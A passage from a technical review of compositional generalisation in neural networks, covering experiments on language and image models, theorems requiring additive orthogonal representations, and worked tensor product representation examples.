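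These differences don't explain everything. With two partners per value, the three colours and three shapes are connected and additive vectors would have been enough, yet the networks still failed. Coverage makes it possible to work out the right answer, but a network trained on few examples of combination may still learn a shortcut. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also did badly when the family of tasks was small.

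Pre-trained image models fall between these extremes. Uselis and colleagues used two partners per value and assumed that the vectors were additive. From CLIP or DINOv2 features, they could identify some properties in unseen pairs with over 90% accuracy, but others much less accurately. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) finds that comparing an image with attributes and objects separately works better than comparing it with a combined vector for each pair, raising accuracy on unseen pairs by 3.85 and 5.04 points for two models. These pairs are unseen in the benchmark's split, but the pre-training images may well have included some of them.

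### Two-step programs in a language model

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, looked for the point at which a language model begins to combine operations it has learned separately. They used a small programming language with 119 operations on coloured grids. The model, Qwen3-8B, receives three pairs of input and output grids and must write the program that turns each input into its output. It couldn't do this at all before the additional training.

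All the training sets included 450 one-step programs. With no two-step programs in training, the model solved no two-step problems. As the number of two-step examples rose to 250, the share of problems it solved in at least one of 64 attempts rose to 33.6%. Similarly, on SCAN, a handful of composed examples raised accuracy from near zero to a substantial level, while examples of the parts alone did not.

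The examples had to require two steps. Mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally, for instance, is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in the language. Accuracy was at or below 1% when the training programs could be reduced to one step in this way. The grids mattered too, because a symmetrical grid may look the same whether or not the program mirrors it. With 100 two-step examples, accuracy was 18.3% if both the programs and the grids ruled out one-step solutions, and 6.9% if only the programs did. Uselis and colleagues' single-partner training has a similar defect, because a simpler rule fits all the data.

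Reinforcement learning didn't extend what the model could do. When the model had first been trained only on one-step examples, reinforcement learning didn't teach it to solve two-step problems. When it had also been trained on 100 two-step examples, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 2.1 points at 64 attempts, but the gain vanished at 512 attempts. Fu and Liu saw the same pattern on their benchmarks, where reinforcement learning mostly improved the model's first choice and made little difference when the model could try many times. In both cases, the model got better at choosing answers it could already produce.

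After training on two-step programs, the model solved only 2.2% of three-step programs. The two-step test mixes two kinds of novelty. A test program may pair two operations that each occurred in the same place in some training program, which makes it a novel set of seen bindings. It may also use an operation that training included only by itself, which makes it a novel binding. Ma and Anand report successes with 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test and argue that the model did more than memorise pairs. However, 250 training programs could contain 139 different pairs, so the count doesn't show how many of the solved pairs were new.

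### Compositional vectors and failure on novel bindings

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks with compositional vectors may still fail on cases such as those in COGS because training shapes the vectors only for the combinations it includes. In their word2vec example, the vector for "queen" ends up near king − man + woman only because the training text uses "queen" in ways that push it there. If the word never appeared in the text, its vector would keep its random initial values, even though the vectors for all the other words would form a compositional system.

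McCoy and colleagues present this as true in principle, because other researchers have questioned how well such analogies hold in real word2vec vectors. They leave it to later work to determine whether the explanation extends to networks that aren't lookup tables.

In SCAN, the network's vector for "jump" was far from its vectors for "run" and "walk" because no training command had required it to treat the words alike. Training on a few more commands with "jump" fixed most of the errors. "Hedgehog" in COGS, which appears in only one training sentence, is a similar case. If the misplaced vector caused the failure, then the failure is weak evidence about how the network binds words to roles, because even a perfect binding operation would have produced a poor result from that vector.

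A transformer, however, computes the vector for hedgehog-as-object from the vector for "hedgehog", rather than looking it up in a table as word2vec does. It uses the same weights for every noun, so a novel binding always receives some vector, which may be the right one. Smolensky and colleagues' digit-copying task is a fairer test of novel bindings because every digit was common in training, and about a third of the standard transformers passed it. Plain networks can therefore handle novel bindings, but a given training run is not guaranteed to produce one that does.

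Another possibility is that the vectors are adequate but the rest of the network fails to use them. Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which output tests measure, from representational systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for. Inferring representational systematicity from behaviour is risky. For example, some animals passed a test of whether they grasp "same" and "different" by responding to how varied the items in a display were, without comparing them.

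In a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, a transformer trained on recombinations of hidden variables encoded those variables clearly enough for a decoder to read them, but it didn't use them to handle new combinations. It succeeded on new combinations only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input.

McCoy and colleagues' test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the networks had trained on the bindings that were left out of the fit. A direct test would withhold the same bindings from both the network and the fit. Researchers could train a network on many sentences with "hedgehog" as a subject but none with it as an object, fit the formula to the remaining bindings, and compare its prediction for hedgehog-as-object with the vector that the network produces. If the two match and the network still answers wrongly, the error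 arises in the later layers. If they don't match, the network's compositional code doesn't extend to bindings absent from its training.

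## What theory says a generalising representation must look like

Experiments can find compositional structure in networks that handle new combinations, but they can't show that every such network needs it. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the vectors of any such network must be sums of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts orthogonal. A concept is a property such as colour, with values such as red and blue. In binding terms, concepts are roles, values are fillers, and the required structure is an additive factorisation.

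### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns a fixed encoder, which turns each combination of values into a vector, and a linear readout, which names the value of each concept by taking weighted sums of the vector's entries. A researcher trains the readout on some combinations and tests it on all of them. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- *Divisibility.* The readout reserves a region of the vector space for every combination.
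- *Transferability.* Whichever permitted training set the researcher uses, the readout classifies every combination correctly.
- *Stability.* Readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Divisibility follows from transferability, and it requires the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. For example, three concepts with two values each have eight combinations, and the readout draws one boundary per concept. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. This minimum doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because a dozen sizes, for instance, can lie along one line.

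The proof also assumes that each concept has two values and that gradient descent trains the readout with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The theorem allows either of two families of training sets. The first contains every set with one more than half of the combinations. The second contains every set made up of one combination and all those that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, and so 1,024 combinations, each set has 513 combinations in the first family and 11 in the second.

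### Why the vectors have to be sums

Two concepts are enough to show how the proof works. If a linear readout can separate the classes, gradient descent with this loss approaches the maximum-margin readout, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on each side. The weights keep growing during training, so the proof rescales them until those nearest examples score 1 and −1.

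Suppose the training set consists of a red circle, a blue circle and a red square. The blue circle is the only blue example, so it must be one of the examples nearest the boundary and score −1 for redness. Each combination of colour and shape is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, and stability makes the readout the same for all these sets. Every red object therefore scores 1 and every blue object −1, whatever its shape. The same argument applies to shape.

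The maximum-margin boundary also cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half, at a right angle. In this training set, the line runs from the blue circle to some point P on the segment between the red circle and the red square. If the blue square replaces the red square, the line runs from the red circle to some point Q on the segment between the blue circle and the blue square. Both sets give the same readout, so the two lines have the same length and lie along the same direction:

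P − blue circle = red circle − Q

So P + Q = red circle + blue circle. The shape readout gives 1 for circles and −1 for squares, so the right-hand side totals 2. The left-hand side can total 2 only if neither P nor Q contains any share of a square. P is therefore the red circle itself, and the colour readout alone determines the step from the blue circle to the red one.

By the same reasoning, the step from the blue square to the red square must be the same. Changing blue to red adds one fixed vector whatever the shape, so the code is a sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Changing the shape doesn't affect the score for redness, so the vector for a change of shape is orthogonal to the vector for a change of colour. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that additive and orthogonal parts guarantee transferability and stability in the same setting.

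### Correct answers without exact sums

The conclusion depends heavily on stability, the requirement that the readout stay the same whichever combinations it is trained on. Suppose the blue circle is at (0, 0), the red circle at (2, 0) and the blue square at (0, 2). An additive code puts the red square at (2, 2). If the red square moves to (2.5, 2.5), the code is no longer additive, yet a maximum-margin readout trained on any three of the combinations still classifies the colour and shape of the fourth correctly. However, the boundary between red and blue changes with the training set. It is x = 1 when training omits the red square and 5x − y = 4 when training omits the blue circle.

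Transfer fails only when the red square moves beyond about (2.73, 2.73). With the red square at (3, 3), a readout trained without the blue square classifies the blue square as a circle. In this example, a code can differ from an exact sum by about half the distance between neighbouring combinations and still allow correct classification. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it. They also construct codes that a linear readout classifies perfectly although sums explain only 32% of the variation in the vectors.

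### How closely image models fit

The same study tested trained models, including CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images paired with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The researchers estimated the part for each value by averaging the vectors of all images with that value. Sums of these parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the vectors on three image sets, compared with 12% to 42% for a network with random weights.

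The parts were also roughly orthogonal. The average overlap (absolute cosine) was 0.09 to 0.12 between directions for different concepts and 0.53 to 0.55 within a concept. In the untrained network, the overlap between concepts was 0.32, so training seems to separate them. But random directions in 768 dimensions, a typical size for these models, would overlap by only about 0.03. The separation was weaker on images labelled with an adjective and a noun. In one CLIP model, the overlap was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, compared with 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives.

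Models that fitted the additive form better were more accurate on unseen combinations. The researchers trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others, and the pattern held when they varied the training share from 0.1% to 99.9%. On two of the image sets, a better fit brought little further gain once accuracy was near its maximum.

Part of this correlation may come from how they measured the fit. They first projected each vector onto the directions that the trained readouts use. If a model encodes a concept poorly, the readout for that concept performs badly and its directions are noisier, which lowers both scores. Stronger models may also do better on both for unrelated reasons.

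### What a fixed compositional code can compute

The readouts in this theorem identify the parts of an input, but many tasks depend on how the parts relate. Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse such tasks for kernel models, in which training changes only a linear readout. They call a code compositionally structured if the overlap between the encodings of two inputs depends only on how many parts the inputs share. A strict tensor product representation (TPR) with orthonormal fillers and roles qualifies, because the dot product of two structures counts their shared bindings.

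They prove that such a model's response to a new input is a sum of values, one for each part and one for each group of parts that occurred together in training. If two parts never occurred together in training, the response is just the sum of their separate values, which explains the limit described earlier on judging whether two items belong to the same class. The model can still learn to rank items, because the difference between two values shows which item is higher.

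When inputs have three parts, the model can also solve tasks where one part is a context that determines which of the other two, the features, gives the answer. It can store a value for each pair of a context and a feature, and set that value to 0 when the context makes the feature irrelevant. It then answers correctly for new pairings of features, as long as each feature has appeared in each context.

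A part that never occurred in training has no value in the sum, so a novel binding adds nothing to the response. This applies to a TPR with orthonormal fillers and roles, a definition that excludes overlapping fillers.

Even when the right sum exists, training may not find it. In one task, the parts stand for numbers from −4 to 4, the answer is their total, and the training set contains every pair that includes a 0. If each part accounts for 40% of the code and the specific pair for 20%, training credits a third of each answer to the pair. That third is lost when the pair is new, so the model's answers are two-thirds of the correct size and 3 + 1 comes out as 2.67. In general, the answers shrink by the factor

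*m* = *pS* / (1 + (*p* − 2)*S*)

where *S* is the share of the code for each part and *p* is the number of values that training pairs with everything. With *p* = 3 and *S* = 0.4, the factor rises to 0.86. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak and found it in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on image versions of the task.

A second failure comes from misleading patterns in the data. In the hardest version of the context task, the context alone predicts the answer for two-thirds of the training examples. Deep networks relied on this shortcut and scored worse than chance on the new pairings. Depth matters too, because in the limit of infinite depth, random ReLU layers encode only the complete combination, and the model becomes a lookup table.

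### A condition on the computation

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a condition on the steps of a computation rather than the geometry of the vectors. According to its theorem, a network provably generalises if and only if its components are connected in the same way as the steps of the task, and each component's output has exactly one value for each distinct result of its step. The proof is machine-checked.

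The main example has three binary inputs and the rule

y = (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. Training covers six of the eight inputs and omits 100 and 110. The network computes a hidden value from x₁ and x₂, then combines it with x₃. If the hidden value distinguishes 10 from 01, the final step meets a new situation on input 100, because training included 10 only with x₃ = 1. If 10 and 01 share one hidden value, the final step already knows the answer from the training input 010.

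A network with this structure and a penalty that compresses the hidden value got both omitted inputs right in all 25 runs. An ordinary network got them wrong every time, and so did versions of the first network trained without the penalty or without two of the training examples.

This network generalises although its hidden code is not additive. Its hidden vector is A for inputs 00 and 11, and B for 01 and 10. In an additive code, the vectors for 00 and 11 would have the same sum as those for 01 and 10, but here the sums are 2A and 2B. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues doesn't apply, because it requires a readout that recovers x₁ and x₂, and the XOR task doesn't require recovering them. A network therefore needn't keep the parts of its input separate if the task depends only on how they combine.

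Li's condition is necessary only in a weak sense, because the proof allows the network's own computation to serve as the correct structure. Any network that answers everything correctly then matches that structure, provided that its components received all their test inputs during training. Li argues informally that a guarantee requires this training coverage or an equivalent constraint, but assumes it rather than proving it.

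The assumption also limits what the theorem can show about novel bindings, because a component that receives "hedgehog" and "object" together was not trained on that pair. The guarantee can still hold if one component recognises that "hedgehog" is a noun and another copies the word without needing its role.

### Where a TPR goes further

In all of this theory, every filler has already appeared in its role, so an additive factorisation is sufficient. Generalising to a novel binding, in which a filler takes a role it has not appeared in, depends on the TPR's use of the same filler vector in every role.

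Suppose that a network has the following vectors for four nouns, and training never used "hedgehogs" as an object:

| Filler | As subject | As object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 1) |
| dogs | (3, 1, 0) | (1, 6, 3) |
| foxes | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 1) |
| hedgehogs | (3, 3, 0) | ? |

In the subject column, hedgehogs = dogs + foxes − cats. If the vectors come from a linearly transformed TPR whose subject matrix maps different fillers to different vectors, the same relation holds between the fillers and therefore also in the object column. The missing entry must be

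(1, 6, 3) + (2, 2, 1) − (0, 2, 1) = (3, 6, 3)

If the code is only an additive factorisation, the relation in the subject column does not constrain the object column, so the missing entry could be any vector.

The TPR formula doesn't always determine the missing entry either. It does so only if the new filler lies in the span (the set of weighted sums) of the fillers already seen in that role. If the subject vector for hedgehogs were (3, 3, 1), no weighted sum of the other three subject vectors could produce the final 1, so the missing entry could again be any vector.

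If every sentence has a subject and an object, adding a constant vector to all the subject vectors and subtracting it from all the object vectors leaves every sentence vector unchanged. Uselis and colleagues prove that a sum determines its parts only up to shifts of this kind. Relations whose weights add up to 1 still hold after such a shift, which is why the weights in the example (1, 1 and −1) have that sum.

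The orthogonality result places a further condition on a TPR because it concerns the readout that training finds. In the first worked example, cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (1, 1), and unbinding recovers every subject exactly. But a maximum-margin readout trained to name the subject of "cats chase cats", "dogs chase cats" and "dogs chase dogs" wrongly answers "dogs" for "cats chase dogs".

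The error arises because the shortest line between the two classes runs from "cats chase cats" to "dogs chase cats". The readout learns that direction, and because the two role vectors overlap, changing the object from cats to dogs also moves the sentence's vector partly along it. If the object role vector is (0, 1) instead, the readout gets all four sentences right. Similarity between role vectors lets learning carry over from one position to the next, but it can also cause errors on new combinations of bindings seen in training.

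### Nonlinear readouts and language

Uselis and colleagues extend their result to networks with nonlinear layers by counting those layers as part of the encoder. The theorem then constrains only the vectors that enter the last linear step, so earlier layers can use some other code, such as Gödel numbers. A program can factorise a Gödel number, but no linear readout can recover three concepts from one dimension. The researchers restrict readouts to linear ones because a sufficiently powerful readout could memorise the answer for every vector, and almost any code would then count as compositional.

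Sentences fit the other premises poorly. A list of concept values records what is present but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how attributes attach to objects or how objects relate, so "a person on a cat" and "a cat on a person" would have the same list. Treating subject and object as separate concepts, as in the table of nouns, avoids this, but then every sentence must have the same fixed set of concepts. Phrases inside phrases add new roles at each level, so a fixed list can cover sentences only up to a chosen depth.

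The theorem's training assumptions are also unrealistic for language. Developers train a language model's encoder and readout together, usually on one large body of text. They don't retrain the readout on many different sets of sentences and require identical probabilities each time, as the theorem assumes. The theorem also starts from an encoder that already gives every unseen combination a vector, and it doesn't explain how training would lead an encoder to put that vector in the right place.
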